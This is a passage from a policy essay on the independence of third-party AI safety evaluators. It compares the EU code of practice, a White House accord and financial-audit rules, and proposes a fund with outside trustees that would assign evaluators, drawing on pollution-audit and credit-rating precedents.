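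*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, an earlier post by Bak-Coleman (2026), argues more broadly that wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that the charities fund evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if oil companies had the same arrangement with the groups that checked on them. The question is fair, but the argument treats very different ties alike. An organisation that gets a third of its income from one company's employees is seriously dependent on them, while a grant that passed through two foundations may create only a slight dependence. If both ties disqualify an evaluator, there may be almost nobody left to do the work.

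The AI Evaluator Forum has since asked for more than disclosure. Its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and no "other significant commercial business" with the developer. It also asks developers to use several evaluators and let them share how their conclusions differ. The forum published the letter on the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, which appears to fail the condition on other business.

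### The EU code and the White House accord

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to let independent outside evaluators test their most capable models for the most serious risks. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk, experience of testing models, good information security and a willingness to protect commercial secrets. Developers must give them enough access and time, and may not store or analyse their test questions without permission, a condition that would have helped with the FrontierMath benchmark.

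A developer can skip the outside test if its model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. It can also skip the test if an early search for evaluators, such as a public call open for 20 working days, finds nobody qualified. The second exemption is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives a developer that doesn't want an outside test some reason to set high requirements for evaluators.

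Under the code, the developer picks the evaluator and would normally pay it. The developer must tell the European Commission's AI Office why it chose that evaluator or why it used none. This requirement is a real check because the office can demand information and fine companies that break the Act. But the explanation goes to the office, and the public may see only a summary of the developer's report.

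The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is much looser. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies promised to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). That is a narrow question for a safety audit, because a model that helps a user make a weapon may be working as its designers intended.

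Anthropic describes the same pledge as a promise to partner with outside "auditors or evaluators", and "evaluators" covers almost any kind of testing. OpenAI presented its agreements with the four assessors as keeping its side of the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this is plausible and praises the choice of assessors. But he points out that the agreements fall short of the promise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI could meet the vaguer pledge without fulfilling this more important promise.

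| | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial audit rules | A committee of the company's board | The company | Fees, changes of auditor and some inspection results |
| AEF-1 | Usually the developer | The developer or donors | The evaluator's policy and disclosures |
| EU code of practice | The developer | Normally the developer | Little directly, though the AI Office can check |
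| White House accord | The companies | Left to the companies | Whatever the companies and auditors choose to publish |

### Should someone else assign the evaluator?

None of these rules takes the choice away from the company. A proposal published by Tech Policy Press would at least have developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund instead of paying evaluators directly. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the founding members and supply the first money. This would stop one developer from punishing an evaluator by withholding a fee. But the forum belongs to the developers, so an evaluator who annoyed all of them could still be punished. The fund would need trustees from outside the industry.

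The best evidence for going further comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required polluting plants to hire and pay an auditor to measure their emissions. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues changed the system for about half of 473 plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

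Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Randomly assigned auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so the effect of random assignment alone cannot be separated from the rest. A smoke measurement is also far easier to repeat than a judgment about whether an AI model has hidden aims.

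Congress considered a similar idea for credit rating agencies, which had given top ratings to bad mortgage bonds before the 2008 crash. The Senate voted in 2010 for a board that would assign agencies to new bonds, but the final law only ordered a study, and the regulator never adopted the plan. One objection was that an agency with guaranteed work has less reason to do it well. An assigning body for AI would therefore need someone to check evaluators' work, so that it could drop those who missed things.

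The usual objection to having a regulator assign AI evaluators is that too few people are qualified. This objection is strong for particular hazards. There may be only three or four teams anywhere that can properly test a model's virology capabilities, and if the regulator assigned a general consultancy instead, a passing result could be worthless.

But assigning evaluators to developers still helps when competent teams are scarce. Suppose there are three such teams, which would wrongly clear a dangerous model 10%, 30% and 60% of the time. A developer that prefers agreeable evaluators will tend to choose the third. Assigning a team at random would lower the average chance of a wrong clearance to 33%. If only one team is competent, an outside body can't choose between teams, but it could still take over paying the team and deciding whether to renew its contract.

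The shortage is also partly due to a lack of money, which is now available. Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest at least $2 billion over five years. If a specialist costs $500,000 a year including computing, that would pay for 800 specialists for those five years, compared with the roughly 35 people at METR. Training them would take years, and many of the best candidates now work for developers. A fund with outside trustees could use the same money to train the same people, without Anthropic choosing who employs them.

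A government would have more authority than a fund to assign evaluators, and could force a developer to admit them. It could also choose them badly or for political reasons, as the dispute over Kennedy's vaccine committee shows. Trump has said he is considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but hasn't named any members. If one board assigned every evaluator, its mistakes would affect every developer at once.

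As a workable first step, developers could pay into a fund whose trustees choose evaluators from a published list of qualified teams. A developer could object to a team only for security reasons or a conflict of interest, and the trustees would publish how often each developer objected. The trustees would also decide whether to bring the team back for the next model. This wouldn't require any more experts than there are today.
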